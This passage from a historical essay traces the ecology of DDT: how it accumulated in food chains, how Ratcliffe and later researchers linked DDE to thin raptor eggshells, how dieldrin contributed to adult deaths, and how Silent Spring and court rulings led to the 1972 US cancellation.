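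In this model, an animal exposed only through food has C*/F = a/k, so the residue becomes more concentrated from prey to predator when a is greater than k. For a fish that eats 2 per cent of its weight a day and absorbs half the DDT in its food, a is 0.01. If the fish loses 0.35 per cent of its residue a day (k = 0.0035), it ends up with nearly three times the concentration in its prey. If it loses 2 per cent a day, it ends up with half the concentration in its prey.

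Experiments support some of this. Rainbow trout exposed for 84 days to DDT in food alone had 1.8 ppm in their bodies, and trout exposed through water alone had 0.72 ppm. Adding the two routes, as the model does, predicts about 2.5 ppm for trout exposed through both, and those trout had 2.3 ppm. If these trout lost DDT as slowly as the fish in the feeding experiment, they were only a quarter of the way to their final level.

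Other fish fit the model less well. Stickel reports that pinfish, a small marine species, reached a steady state in about two weeks. They levelled off at 4 ppm in water with 0.0001 ppm of DDT, and at 12 ppm in water with ten times as much, where the model predicts 40. In cutthroat trout given a small dose in food once a week, residues were about 4 ppm after 49 weeks and did not rise further over the next 30. The figure of 198 days describes one experiment, and other species or doses may give very different results. Stickel called the steady state an oversimplified account of many processes in different organs, and noted that few experiments had lasted long enough to demonstrate a steady state.

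### Why field observers found so few bodies

In some sprayed areas, Buckley writes, the insects that birds ate contained DDT at higher concentrations than those that killed birds in the laboratory. Yet observers found few dead birds and counted about as many live ones as before. Biologists at Patuxent set out to learn how many deaths such observers would miss.

Researchers put out dead birds and recorded how long the carcasses remained visible. According to Buckley's summary, trained observers could not find 30 to 90 per cent of the small birds placed four days earlier along a power line through a wood. They had overlooked some, but beetles had buried many others and scavengers had carried more away. Carcasses disappeared at quite different rates in different places, and in a Texas test 87 per cent of quail carcasses were still visible after three days.

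Searchers also missed some of the carcasses that remained. In one Fish and Wildlife Service trial, two men independently searched four routes on which colleagues had placed 32 carcasses. One found 18 and the other 20, or about 60 per cent. If scavengers and beetles have left only a third of the bodies when a search begins, a searcher who finds 60 per cent of those will count one death in five.

Finding bodies was strong evidence of poisoning, because people rarely see dead animals in normal conditions. During a study of heptachlor in Arkansas, searchers spent more than 134 hours on treated and untreated land and found only two toads, a lizard and a fledgling, all killed by a bulldozer. A biologist who found several dead robins on one lawn therefore had good reason to suspect poison, but could learn much less from finding none.

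Counts of live birds could miss deaths because newcomers took over the empty territories. In June 1962 Chandler Robbins and colleagues at Patuxent measured how much this could mislead observers. They removed 88 of the roughly 200 territorial males of nine common species, or 44 per cent, from 100 acres of forest. Two observers then made eight census trips each and estimated that males of these species had declined by 27 and 31 per cent. But their counts of males of species left in place also fell, by 16 and 20 per cent respectively, because birds sing less as the season goes on. Subtracting this seasonal decline leaves a detected loss of 11 per cent for each observer, a quarter of the true loss.

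Leg bands gave a better result because they let the researchers tell survivors from replacements. The researchers had banded birds before the removal, and afterwards they recaptured 44 per cent fewer birds of these species than on similar dates the year before. This method required netting the birds before the spraying.

Repeated spraying could reduce bird populations enough for an ordinary census to detect. In the four-year experiment, three species declined: American redstarts by 44 per cent, parula warblers by 40 per cent and red-eyed vireos by 28 per cent, according to Stickel. Because these species were so common, the total bird population fell by 26 per cent. Redstarts dropped at once, but the other two declined more slowly, and a single season's count could easily have missed their declines.

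Some animals died long after they had eaten the poison. Body fat stores DDT, which keeps it away from the nerves, but an animal that loses weight releases the DDT as it burns the fat. In one experiment, quail ate food with 25 ppm of DDT for six months and none died. The researchers then shortened the hours of light, which made the birds moult and stop breeding, and eight of the 23 died, compared with none of 24 undosed quail. If DDT had made no difference, the chance of all eight deaths falling in the dosed group would be about 1 in 640.

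Even a small disturbance might be enough to kill cowbirds that had eaten DDT. Of 50 birds fed 40 ppm for eight weeks, two died during the dosing. Seven more died in the four weeks after they returned to clean food, six of them after somebody had entered their cage or the one next to it to catch birds. In the wild, a hard winter or a long migration could have the same effect as the shortened days, and the bird might die hundreds of miles from the field where it had picked up the DDT.

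Fish could pass lethal DDT residues to their young. In some DDT-treated waters in New York State, lake trout eggs hatched normally, but the fry died as they absorbed the last of the yolk. Deaths began at a DDT concentration of about 2.9 ppm in the fry, and none survived at 5 ppm or more. Counts of adult fish or hatched eggs would not have shown the harm at first, but some lakes stopped producing young trout.

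### Shark livers and a neglected theory

In the late 1950s researchers found DDT and its breakdown products in the liver of a shark. Nobody had sprayed the sea, and the researchers did not believe the result. Buckley describes how they ruled out the other explanations one by one. They first assumed that the sample had been contaminated by accident, but a second sample, taken with special precautions, also contained DDT. They next supposed that DDT occurred naturally in sharks, but shark liver oil from before its introduction contained none. They then guessed that somebody had dumped DDT in that part of the ocean. They accepted that DDT had travelled only after analysts found small amounts in sharks and other marine fish over a wide area.

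These doubts were reasonable. Müller's glass box had gone on killing flies after a careful cleaning, so it was sensible to suspect stray DDT in the laboratory first. Analysts could also mistake other substances for DDT. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen identified polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals that had been interfering with measurements of DDT in marine animals. The old liver oil was still a good test, because it came from the same kind of animal but had been collected before anyone used DDT.

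Biologists already knew that spray drifted and that less than half of what a plane released commonly reached its target, but most observers had thought of drift as a problem for neighbouring streams and pastures. In the mid-1960s, researchers found DDT and its breakdown products in penguins and seals from the Antarctic, and later in fur seals from the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea. Biologists could no longer assume that the unsprayed land they used for comparison was free of DDT.

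In 1942 Raymond Lindeman's *The trophic-dynamic aspect of ecology* described a lake as a series of feeding levels through which energy passes from plants to grazers and then to predators. Each level passes on only part of the energy it receives, so a small weight of predators depends on a much larger weight of prey. Anyone who combined this theory with what scientists knew about DDT by 1946 could have predicted that predators would accumulate the chemical.

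The committee that published Buckley's case study thought researchers might have understood DDT much faster if this way of thinking had taken hold before 1950. Most ecologists had not yet adopted it at the end of the war. The committee's judgement is plausible, but it has the benefit of hindsight. Lindeman wrote about energy, which animals use up, so somebody still had to realise that a persistent poison would behave differently. The theory could have led biologists to examine grebes and falcons, but not to measure their eggshells, which in 1967 began to explain why birds of prey were declining.

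### Pest outbreaks and resistance

DDT also disrupted food chains by killing some species and sparing others, as with the red mites in apple orchards. Something similar may have happened in Illinois, where corn borers increased by 160 per cent after a campaign that used dieldrin, another organochlorine, against Japanese beetles.

Total numbers could stay the same while the mix of species changed. Within a year after planes sprayed 72,000 acres of the Yellowstone River watershed, stream invertebrates were as numerous as before, but there were fewer stoneflies and mayflies and more caddis flies and true flies. In the Miramichi River in New Brunswick, half a pound of DDT per acre most harmed the larger insects, which are the main food of the larger young salmon. Spraying in 1956 nearly wiped out the salmon that had hatched the year before, and the few survivors were thin. The stream's insects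 took up to four years to recover.

Few users had planned for resistance either, although Wigglesworth had suspected in 1945 that it would come. A simple calculation shows how DDT could work superbly against houseflies in southern Italy one year and fail the next. Suppose one fly in 10,000 can survive DDT and passes this ability to all its offspring, and that each spraying kills 99 per cent of the others. The first spraying leaves about 100 ordinary flies for each resistant one. If both kinds then breed equally well, resistant flies make up about 1 per cent of the new population. A second spraying raises their share to about half, and a third to 99 per cent. Real inheritance is more complicated, but the first sprayings look completely successful even as they increase the share of resistant flies, which later sprayings cannot kill.

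As late as 1956, nine years after the failure in Italy, some specialists still did not recognize resistance. By 1972 more than 200 species of invertebrates were resistant to DDT or to one of two other groups of insecticides, and some were resistant to all three. They included mosquitoes that carry malaria, so resistance affected public health as well as farming. Resistance also led entomologists to look for methods that relied less on chemicals. One of these, integrated pest management, uses knowledge of the pest's life history and combines sparing use of insecticide with other controls.

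Some vertebrates also became resistant, which could increase the danger to their predators. In parts of the American South with a long history of pesticide use, researchers found fish that tolerated doses lethal to other fish of the same species. They caught no top predators in nearly 100 hours of collecting where these fish lived. Stickel suggested that the fish might survive by storing more of the poison, which would make them more dangerous for larger fish and birds to eat.

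## 1958 to 1972: how the decline of birds of prey was traced to thin eggshells

By the late 1950s, biologists knew that predators accumulated DDT and that enough of it could kill them, but nobody yet suspected that it affected eggshells. The first evidence came from Derek Ratcliffe, who kept finding broken eggs in peregrine eyries, the cliff ledges where these falcons nest.

### Broken eggs and empty cliffs

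In 1958 Ratcliffe described 14 British eyries where eggs had broken or disappeared. Thirteen were among the 59 eyries with eggs that he saw from 1951 to 1956, and only one was among the 35 he saw in the previous six years. On 12 April 1951 he got within about 15 yards of a nest unnoticed and watched the female eating her own eggs. He considered crows, human disturbance and a shortage of food as causes, but found none convincing. He concluded that the parents had eaten most of the broken eggs, though he could not explain why. He described one broken shell as normal in thickness, but the thinning he later discovered amounts to less than a tenth of a millimetre, which is hard to judge by eye.

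Ratcliffe asked other observers for similar records. One reply, *Eggs Disappearing from Peregrine Eyries*, came from Montreal, where a pair of peregrines had occupied the Sun Life Assurance Company's building for 13 years. Eggs broke there in 1947 and the birds ate their eggs in 1948, according to Harrell's notes of a 1969 meeting, in *Raptor Research Foundation Meeting*.

Pigeon fanciers complained that there were too many peregrines and that the falcons were killing more and more of their birds, so Ratcliffe led a national survey in 1961–62, which revealed that peregrine numbers had fallen. Shore and Taggart (2019), in *Population-level impacts of chemical contaminants on apex avian species*, report that peregrines occupied less than half as many territories as in the 1930s, and that only 21 per cent of the occupied territories produced young.

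Peregrines had previously been very hard to get rid of. During the war, people systematically shot and trapped them along the south coast of England to protect the military's carrier pigeons, but the falcons returned soon after the killing stopped. Unmated birds usually fill vacancies at good cliffs, much as newcomers replaced the songbirds at Patuxent. An observer who checked only whether a cliff was occupied could therefore have found nothing wrong for years while few or no young hatched there.

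### What the suspects looked like in 1965

Joseph Hickey, an ornithologist at the University of Wisconsin, brought together peregrine specialists from several countries from 29 August to 1 September 1965. They found that the species had collapsed across much of Europe and North America at about the same time. It no longer bred in the United States east of the Mississippi. *Peregrine falcon populations* (Hickey, 1969) contains the papers and discussions from the meeting.

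In *Peregrines and Pesticides in Alaska*, Cade, White and Haugh list the four main points raised against pesticides at the conference, none of which concerned thin eggshells. The failures began when the new insecticides came into heavy use. Peregrines had disappeared where use was heavy and survived where it was light. Everywhere, odd breeding behaviour such as egg-eating appeared some years before the adults vanished. Chemists had analysed peregrines and their eggs only in England, where they found high pesticide residues.

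None of this evidence proved much by itself. Many things besides pesticides changed after 1945, and farming regions differ from wilderness in many ways. The high residues were more specific evidence, but healthy birds carried residues too.

In 1966, Cade, White and Haugh found 17 pairs of peregrines along 172 miles of the Yukon River, about as many as in 1951, and the birds were raising young at a good rate. Yet the fat of four adults averaged 622 ppm of DDE by dry weight. Two eggs contained about 14 ppm of all residues combined by wet weight, close to the average for British eggs, most of which came from failing nests. Ospreys in Connecticut were failing with less than half as much in their eggs. Cade and colleagues concluded that either the pesticide hypothesis was wrong or the Yukon birds were close to a dangerous threshold.

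They also had no established mechanism. Most researchers had looked for infertile eggs or deformed embryos. Ratcliffe had suggested that pesticides, as nerve poisons, disturbed the parents' behaviour. Cade and colleagues proposed instead that DDT stimulated liver enzymes that break down sex hormones, an effect pharmacologists had found in rats and other mammals. Either idea could explain why a falcon would eat her eggs even if the shells were normal.

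### Weighing old eggs

Ratcliffe needed to know whether modern eggs differed from those laid before the war. Collectors had been taking peregrine eggs for generations and had recorded where and when they found them. They emptied each egg through a small drilled hole, so Ratcliffe could not measure the shell's thickness directly without risking damage, but he could weigh the shell and measure its length and breadth.

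A large egg has a heavier shell than a small one of the same thickness, so weight alone would not do. The weight of a shell is roughly its surface area times its thickness times its density, and the surface area is roughly proportional to length times breadth. Dividing by these two therefore gives a number that tracks thickness:

index = shell weight in milligrams ÷ (length × breadth, both in millimetres).

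An egg 52 mm long and 41 mm broad with a shell weighing 3,900 mg has an index of 3,900 ÷ (52 × 41), or 1.83. If the shell weighed 19 per cent less, the index would be 1.48. The index would also fall if the shell became less dense without becoming thinner.

According to the blog Birds Outside My Window, Ratcliffe began with eggs in the British Museum's natural history collection and 30 from recent surveys. He then added eggs from other collections and arranged the results by year. Individual shells varied a good deal, but the average was steady from 1900 to the mid-1940s, then dropped abruptly and stayed down.

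In *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*, Ratcliffe reported that eggshells had thinned by 19.1 per cent in peregrines, 17.2 per cent in sparrowhawks and 9.9 per cent in golden eagles. In the first two species, the thinning began in 1946–47, was greatest in 1948–50 and persisted until 1969. The eagles' shells had probably begun to thin by 1951.

The difference between old and new eggs probably reflected a change in the birds. If shells had simply gained weight in storage, the difference would have grown gradually with age instead of appearing within a year or two. Ratcliffe also found no significant change in eight other species, including the buzzard, the raven and the guillemot. A fault in the collections or in his method should have affected their eggs as well.

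The 1967 paper also updated the counts of broken eggs. Ratcliffe had records of breakage in 3 of 109 peregrine eyries from 1904–50 and 47 of 168 from 1951–66, an increase from 3 to 28 per cent. For golden eagles the count rose from 2 of 35 nests to 12 of 48, and for sparrowhawks from 1 of 24 to 8 of 27. In each of these smaller samples, chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about one time in 50. These counts are weaker evidence than the shells because they depend on how often people visited nests and what they recorded. Shells were thinnest by 1948–50, but breakage became common in the records only after 1950. The small number of nests and the reliance on single visits may explain the delay.

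Thin shells could nevertheless explain why the birds ate their own eggs. Birds tend to destroy damaged eggs, so Ratcliffe proposed that thin-shelled eggs cracked more often by accident and the parents then ate them. The egg-eating was therefore probably a normal response to a cracked egg, although it had looked deranged.

### The same year on another continent

Hickey and Anderson repeated the work with American eggs and published the results in 1968. The shells of three species of birds of prey whose numbers had collapsed were at least 19 per cent thinner, and the thinning had begun in 1947. A British disease, a run of bad weather or a local shortage of calcium was unlikely to explain thinning that began in both countries within a year. The new insecticides had come into general use in both countries at about that time.

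The two researchers also compared herring gull eggs collected from five states in 1967 and found thinner shells where organochlorine residues were higher. A post-war change other than DDT that affected all gulls equally could not have caused this difference.

The timing of the thinning did not point to DDT alone. In Britain, DDT and lindane, another organochlorine, both came into general use in 1946–48, and Ratcliffe suspected both. Industrial PCBs had also been increasing. Dieldrin was easier to exclude as the original cause, because Britain adopted it and related insecticides only after 1955, about eight years after shells became thin. Shore and Taggart write that chemists later found DDE in peregrine shells dating from 1947 onwards.

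By Ratcliffe's account, DDT was used in homes, gardens and orchards and on livestock before it reached general agriculture, so birds could have been exposed to it in 1947 even if British farmers used little. Researchers who measured doses also found that a small amount can thin shells considerably.

### Feeding DDE to ducks and kestrels

Comparing wild eggs could not fully separate the effects of different pollutants, because the pollutants tend to occur together. Among 315 clutches of British sparrowhawk eggs, for example, those with more DDE generally also had more PCBs and dieldrin. In an experiment, researchers can feed birds one chemical and hold everything else constant.

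The peregrine was impractical for experiments because hardly anyone had bred it in captivity. At Patuxent, Richard Porter and Stanley Wiemeyer instead used the American kestrel, a small falcon then called the sparrow hawk, and got it to breed in small pens about as well as it did in the wild. This made controlled tests on falcons possible, and Cade called it a major breakthrough at the 1969 meeting.

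In their first experiment, one group's food contained 5 ppm of DDT and 1 ppm of dieldrin, close to what wild birds might eat, and another group's contained three times as much of each. Some birds on the higher dose died. *Dieldrin and DDT* (Porter and Wiemeyer, 1969) reported that more eggs disappeared, parents destroyed more eggs, and the shells were thinner. The researchers had reproduced the pattern Ratcliffe had seen on the cliffs, but could not tell which chemical was responsible.

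In the next experiment, reported in *DDE thins eggshells of captive American kestrels*, Wiemeyer and Porter (1970) gave the birds only DDE, and their eggshells still became thinner. According to Harrell, other researchers at Patuxent found the same in mallards, whose shells thinned with only 3 ppm of DDE in their food. Mallards given 10 ppm also laid eggs whose shells had significantly less calcium.

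These results were stronger evidence than another hundred wild eggs would have been. The treated and untreated birds had the same housing and food apart from the DDE, so only the DDE could plausibly explain the difference in their shells. However, something else could still have been thinning shells in the wild.

Jeffrey Lincer tested this with kestrels in *DDE-induced eggshell-thinning in the American kestrel* (1975). He fed captive birds different amounts of DDE, then measured the DDE in their eggs and the thickness of the shells. He compared these with eggs from wild kestrels near Ithaca, New York, whose shells were about 10 per cent thinner than before DDT. The relationship between DDE and thinning was the same in both groups. If PCBs or another pollutant had caused much of the thinning in the wild, the wild shells should have been thinner than captive ones with the same amount of DDE.

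### How much DDE thins a shell

The size of the effect depends on the dose in a particular way. Blus, Gish and colleagues (1972), in *Logarithmic Relationship of DDE Residues to Eggshell Thinning*, worked with brown pelican eggs and found that thickness falls with the logarithm of the DDE concentration. With T for thickness and D for the concentration of DDE in the egg,

T = a − b log₁₀ D,

where a and b are constants for the species. Each doubling of DDE then removes the same thickness of shell, whether it goes from 1 ppm to 2 or from 50 to 100.

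In *DDT and dieldrin*, Olsen, Emison and colleagues later fitted an equation of this form to 137 Australian peregrine eggs, using an index like Ratcliffe's in place of thickness: index = 1.888 − 0.281 log D. A tenfold increase in DDE lowers the index by 0.281, about 15 per cent of a normal value, and a doubling lowers it by 0.085. The equation applies only to contaminated eggs, because at zero DDE it would give an infinitely thick shell.

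Such a curve helps explain the shape of Ratcliffe's graph. If the first small residues cause most of the thinning, shells should thin abruptly when DDT arrives and then change much less as its use grows, as they did in Britain between 1947 and 1969.

Blus and colleagues found a similar pattern in different species, but at different levels of DDE. This partly resolves the confusion of 1966, when failing ospreys had much lower residues in their eggs than some other birds. A concentration that severely harms one species may be tolerable for another, so a table that mixes species will show no clear pattern.

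The Yukon puzzle also began to clear up. In *DDE Residues and Eggshell Changes in Alaskan Falcons and Hawks*, Cade, Lincer and colleagues (1971) found that the eggshells of peregrines in Alaska's northern forests, including the Yukon birds, had thinned by 16.8 per cent. Shells had thinned by 21.7 per cent in tundra peregrines, 7.5 per cent in Aleutian peregrines and 3.3 per cent in rough-legged hawks, but not at all in gyrfalcons. Peregrines in the Alaskan Arctic then declined. Cade and colleagues had raised two possibilities, a threshold or a mistaken hypothesis, and the threshold now seemed much more likely.

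### Inside the shell gland

Biologists established that DDE thins shells before they understood how. The hormone theory was popular at first, and Hickey presented it at the 1969 meeting as if it were settled. In 1970, Joel Bitman and colleagues proposed that DDT inhibits carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps make the shell's calcium carbonate. Other researchers soon disputed the idea. *Shell thinning in avian eggs by environmental pollutants*, a 1973 review, cites the Bitman study among many others.

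In thin peregrine and sparrowhawk shells examined later, the two main layers were thinner in roughly the same proportion. The gland had probably deposited the whole shell too slowly, because laying too early would have cut short the outer layer but left the inner one normal. The sparrowhawks' surface layer was especially thin, which may mean that deposition also stopped slightly early. The shells had lost proportionately more strength than thickness, so a 19 per cent loss of thickness was more serious than it sounds.

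Experiments on ducks pointed to a direct effect on enzymes in the shell gland, the part of the oviduct where the shell forms. It is uncertain which enzyme matters, but that does little to weaken the case against DDE, because a feeding experiment shows that a chemical has an effect even if nobody can explain it.

### Hens, thrushes and other exceptions

DDE does not thin the eggshells of all birds. Ratcliffe found eight unaffected species, although some of them may simply have taken in less of it, and domestic hens hardly respond to it. The hens are sometimes offered as a reason to doubt the whole account, but the claim was never that DDE affects every species. They are more important as a warning about testing. Because hens are cheap and lay almost daily, a laboratory looking for effects on eggs in 1945 might well have chosen them and passed DDT as harmless.

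Shells can also thin for other reasons. Rhys Green reported in 1998 that the eggshells of British thrushes had been thinning over a long period that began before DDT. Anyone who found thin thrush shells in the 1960s and blamed DDT could have been wrong. Small losses in Ratcliffe's data, such as 5 per cent in rooks from 1958, call for similar caution. But the slow thinning of thrush shells does not explain why peregrine shells thinned by nearly a fifth within a couple of years, or why a similar drop began at the same time in America.

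### What killed the adults

The claim that thin eggshells caused the population crash in Britain is much weaker than the claim that DDE thinned the shells. In April 1970, *Pesticides and the Reproduction of Birds*, published in Scientific American, attributed the declines in Europe and America to failed breeding rather than the killing of adults. But Ratcliffe wrote in the same year that unusually heavy adult deaths had evidently played a part in the British crashes after 1955.

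The main suspect was dieldrin. British farmers treated seed with it and with aldrin, which turns into dieldrin in the body. Birds that ate the seed died in the fields, and so did predators that ate the birds. Shore and Taggart report that peregrines declined most where there was most arable farming, and that the decline followed the introduction of these seed treatments. They attribute the decline mainly to deaths from dieldrin and consider it unclear how much DDE hastened it.

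The timing supports them. Shells had been thin since 1947, but numbers crashed only after 1955. Surviving adults can hide a breeding failure for a while, but only about 74 per cent of adult sparrowhawks survive from one year to the next. If no young had joined the population after 1947, only 0.74⁸, or 9 per cent, of the adults would have been left by 1955. Sparrowhawks must therefore have kept raising a fair number of young despite their thin shells.

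*Effects of dieldrin on population growth rates of sparrowhawks 1963-1986* gives the most detailed calculation. At least 29 per cent of sparrowhawks found dead in an eastern area of heavy use between 1963 and 1975 had died of dieldrin, compared with 6 per cent further west. Deaths at the eastern rate would reduce a population by nearly a fifth each year, whereas a healthy, growing population could withstand the loss of half its young. But survivors would do better as numbers fell, and the model population levelled off at 64 per cent of its former size, so poisoning deaths alone would not explain the whole decline. The study concludes that dieldrin must also have harmed birds it did not kill outright. Poor breeding caused by DDE could also have contributed to the rest of the decline.

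A change in farming provided a further test. In eastern England, dieldrin residues in sparrowhawks began to fall in about 1975, after farmers stopped using dieldrin on autumn-sown cereals, but DDE residues did not begin to fall until about 1980. Newton and Wyllie (1993), in *Recovery of a sparrowhawk population in relation to declining pesticide contamination*, found that the birds returned to nest in one district in 1979, while DDE was still high, after an absence of about 20 years.

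DDE still mattered, because thin shells would have left peregrines with fewer spare young to replace poisoned adults. On the south coast, such young had refilled empty cliffs after the war. Oli, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive performance of peregrine falcons relative to the use of organochlorine pesticides*, used records of 315 nest sites in southern Scotland and found that breeding improved greatly as organochlorine use fell, especially in the more heavily farmed south-east. Their data cannot easily separate the effects of DDT from those of dieldrin because Britain restricted both over the same decades.

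DDE can also kill adults directly. Porter and Wiemeyer (1972) reported in *DDE at low dietary levels kills captive American kestrels* that two of 14 male kestrels died after more than a year on food containing 2.8 ppm of DDE. The two birds' brains contained 213 and 301 ppm of DDE, while the average was 15 ppm in birds that the researchers killed for comparison.

It is therefore about as certain as anything in field biology that DDE thinned the shells of peregrines and several other birds, and that many eggs broke as a result. But the common claim that DDT wiped out Britain's peregrines by thinning their eggshells is overstated. The same claim about American peregrines may be closer to the truth, but we cannot tell from the British calculations.

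### Dating the delay

For the peregrine, the four intervals come out roughly as follows.

| Interval | Began with | Ended with | Years |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Onset | Civilian sale of DDT, 1945 | First thin shells, 1947 | 2 |
| Detection | First thin shells, 1947 | Ratcliffe's report of broken eggs, 1958 | 11 |
| Attribution | Report of broken eggs, 1958 | Ratcliffe's paper on shells, 1967 | 9 |
| Action | Paper on shells, 1967 | American order takes effect, end of 1972 | 5 |

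The table combines a British discovery with an American sale and an American ban. In Britain, DDT came into general use in 1946–48, so onset was almost immediate, and a complete ban came only in the 1980s. If detection were dated from the survey of 1961–62, it would take about four years longer and attribution about four years less. If attribution ended in 1970, with the kestrels that ate only DDE, it would take three years longer and leave just over two for action.

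Going by these dates, detection took longest, even though the thinning was at its worst by 1950. Nobody had a reason to weigh shells until eggs began to break, and even then Ratcliffe first looked for the cause in the parent birds.

Ratcliffe needed the old eggs for comparison. If he had started measuring fresh eggs in 1958, when he published on the breakages, he would have found much the same thickness every year until 1967 and might have taken it for normal. Collectors had gathered the older eggs because they wanted handsome specimens for their cabinets, and many bird lovers regarded them as a threat to the peregrine.

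## 1962 to 1973: Silent Spring and the American decision to end farm use

Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in September 1962, nearly five years before Ratcliffe reported that peregrine eggshells had thinned, so she could not use what later became the strongest evidence against DDT. She argued that people had spread long-lasting poisons over farms, forests and suburbs without first finding out their effects, and that most of those exposed had never consented.

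Ten years later the American government ended nearly all farm use of DDT. The evidence was much better by then, but it did not settle whether DDT caused cancer in people or how much cotton growers would lose without it. Officials and judges had to decide which side should lose if those questions remained unanswered.

### Carson's argument about knowledge

Carson was a marine biologist who had edited publications for the US Fish and Wildlife Service. She did no experiments on pesticides herself. Her evidence came from other people's research, including Barker's work on robins and earthworms, and studies of the deaths of grebes at Clear Lake and the loss of young salmon in the Miramichi.

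Carson objected that companies and officials had given insecticides to people who knew little of the danger, after hardly any research into their effects on soil, water, wildlife or human beings. She did not argue that insecticides "must never be used". DDT's persistence made the lack of knowledge more dangerous, because nobody could remove it from the environment after discovering a mistake.

Carson also explained why the usual tests would miss some harms. Toxicologists tested one chemical at a time, but people took in residues of many. When scientists at the Food and Drug Administration gave animals malathion, a fairly mild insecticide, together with a related one, the poisoning was up to 50 times as severe as the sum of the two effects would predict. By Carson's count, manufacturers had introduced more than 200 basic pesticides since the mid-1940s. That makes more than 19,900 possible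 pairs, far more than any laboratory could test.

Carson described a drop in the number of young bald eagles, along with an experiment by James DeWitt of the Fish and Wildlife Service. DeWitt had fed DDT to quail through the breeding season. The adults survived and laid normal numbers of fertile eggs, but few hatched. Carson concluded that parents were passing the poison to their young and that it killed the embryos. She was right to look at reproduction rather than adult deaths, but the main problem for falcons and eagles turned out to be thin eggshells, which nobody had yet discovered.

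Carson asked for restraint. She quoted with approval a Dutch plant-protection official who advised growers to spray as little as possible, and she devoted her last chapter to alternatives, such as releasing sterilized male screwworm flies, spreading insect diseases and importing a pest's natural enemies. When she testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1963, she also asked for a citizen's right to be secure at home against poisons that other people applied, which was much the same protection Mamie Ella Plyler and Dottie Colson had wanted in Claxton.

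### How her claims have fared

Later research upheld most of what Carson wrote about ecology. DDT builds up in predators and travels far from where people spray it, and insects became resistant to it. She also warned that heavy spraying would ruin insecticides for disease control, and malaria mosquitoes did become resistant. The cause of the grebe deaths at Clear Lake is less certain than she suggested, since mercury may have contributed.

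Her chapter on cancer was weaker. She noted that cancer's share of American deaths had risen from 4 per cent in 1900 to 15 per cent in 1958. Much of that rise had nothing to do with pesticides, because fewer people were dying young of infections and many more were smoking. She also told of a woman who sprayed her basement with DDT against spiders and later died of leukaemia, but a single case can't show that the spray caused the disease.

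Carson had better evidence from animals. Government scientists had found liver tumours in rats fed DDT but were unsure how to classify them, and Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute rated DDT a chemical carcinogen. Later studies in mice strengthened the suspicion. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans, though it judged the evidence from people limited. Carson was therefore right to treat cancer as a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that DDT caused it on the scale her chapter suggested.

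Some critics attacked Carson as if she had proposed giving up pest control, which she had not. Robert White-Stevens, a spokesman for the chemical industry, warned that following her would return humanity to the Dark Ages. Ira Baldwin, a bacteriologist who had chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on pesticides and wildlife, made a much better criticism in *Science*, where he compared the book to a prosecutor's plea. Carson had described the damage at length but said little about the crops and lives that pesticides saved, so readers could not use the book to judge whether a particular use was worth its harm.

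The book also gave little help in choosing between pesticides. Carson condemned both the persistent organochlorines and the organophosphates, which break down faster but are far more poisonous to the person handling them. A cotton grower who could not yet do without chemicals needed to know which was worse. Nine years later that question took up a good part of the government's hearings on DDT.

### What the President's scientists recommended

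In August 1962, after *The New Yorker* printed long extracts from *Silent Spring*, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether the government would look into pesticides. A panel of his Science Advisory Committee published its report, *Use of Pesticides*, in May 1963.

The panel agreed with the industry that the country needed pesticides to produce food and control disease. But it accepted Carson's main complaint, that people were using long-lasting chemicals without knowing enough about them, and it credited her with alerting the public. It recommended an orderly reduction in persistent pesticides and wrote that "elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal". It also urged Congress to abolish registration under protest, a loophole that since 1947 had let makers keep disputed products on sale. Congress did so the next year.

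The panel wanted safety tests to follow reproduction through at least two generations in at least two warm-blooded species. This was an improvement on counting deaths within 30 days. But a company could have met this standard by testing only rats and mice, and DDT could have passed without the company learning anything about its effect on eggshells.

The panel set no date for reaching its goal. The decision stayed with the Department of Agriculture, which also advised farmers on what to spray.

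### A "substantial question" of safety

In 1967 a group of scientists and a lawyer on Long Island founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) to fight DDT in court. On 31 October 1969, EDF and three other conservation groups asked the Secretary of Agriculture to begin cancelling every registration of DDT and to suspend its sale in the meantime. The Secretary issued cancellation notices for a few uses, including elm spraying and household products, and invited comments on most of the others. He did not answer the request for suspension. In May 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington treated his silence as a refusal and told him to rule on the request and give reasons.

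That August the department cancelled DDT's registrations for 50 food crops, livestock and several other uses, according to EPA. Cotton, by far the largest use, was not among them. The Secretary had found that large doses of DDT caused cancer in test animals, that nobody knew what small doses did to people, and that DDT was toxic to certain birds, bees and fish. He concluded that its use should continue to decline in an orderly way while his department studied which uses were essential.

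The court decided that this was not enough. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), Chief Judge David Bazelon held that the pesticide law required the government to issue cancellation notices whenever there was a substantial question about a product's safety. He wrote that officials who waited for certainty would hold hearings "too seldom and too late". The Secretary's own findings showed that he had such a question about DDT. He could study it further, but only through the public procedure Congress had provided.

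A serious doubt triggered the notice. The maker could then ask for a committee of scientists, a public hearing or both, and could keep selling the product until the government reached a final decision. The burden was on the maker to prove the product safe. The government could still keep a risky pesticide on the market if its benefits were large enough, and Bazelon thought disease control should count for more than protecting a commercial crop. But officials had to weigh those benefits at the public hearing and could not use them as a reason to avoid holding one.

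This is a precautionary rule, although Bazelon did not call it one. It required the government to act on a doubt, before anyone had established the harm, whereas under the 1947 law the government had to prove its case in court to stop a sale. The new rule was also fairly mild, because at first it compelled only a notice and, if the maker objected, a public inquiry. It makes sense to set a low threshold for acting, because ignoring a justified doubt would let the harm continue, which is worse than the maker losing some money and time over a groundless one.

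The weakness of cancellation was that sales continued during the process. The court also had to consider suspension, which the law allowed when a pesticide posed an "imminent hazard to the public". Bazelon accepted the Secretary's existing view that a hazard could be imminent even if its effects would not appear for many years, and that the public included fish and wildlife. But he left the decision to the government and asked only that it give its reasons. EPA, which had taken over pesticide regulation in December 1970, issued the cancellation notices in January 1971 and chose not to suspend. Americans used about 25 million pounds of DDT over the next two years.

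Government lawyers later stated the rule on proof even more strongly. Citing a 1976 ruling, they wrote in a Department of Justice brief that the burden of showing that a pesticide meets the legal standard rests "at all times" on whoever wants to keep it registered.

### Seven months of testimony

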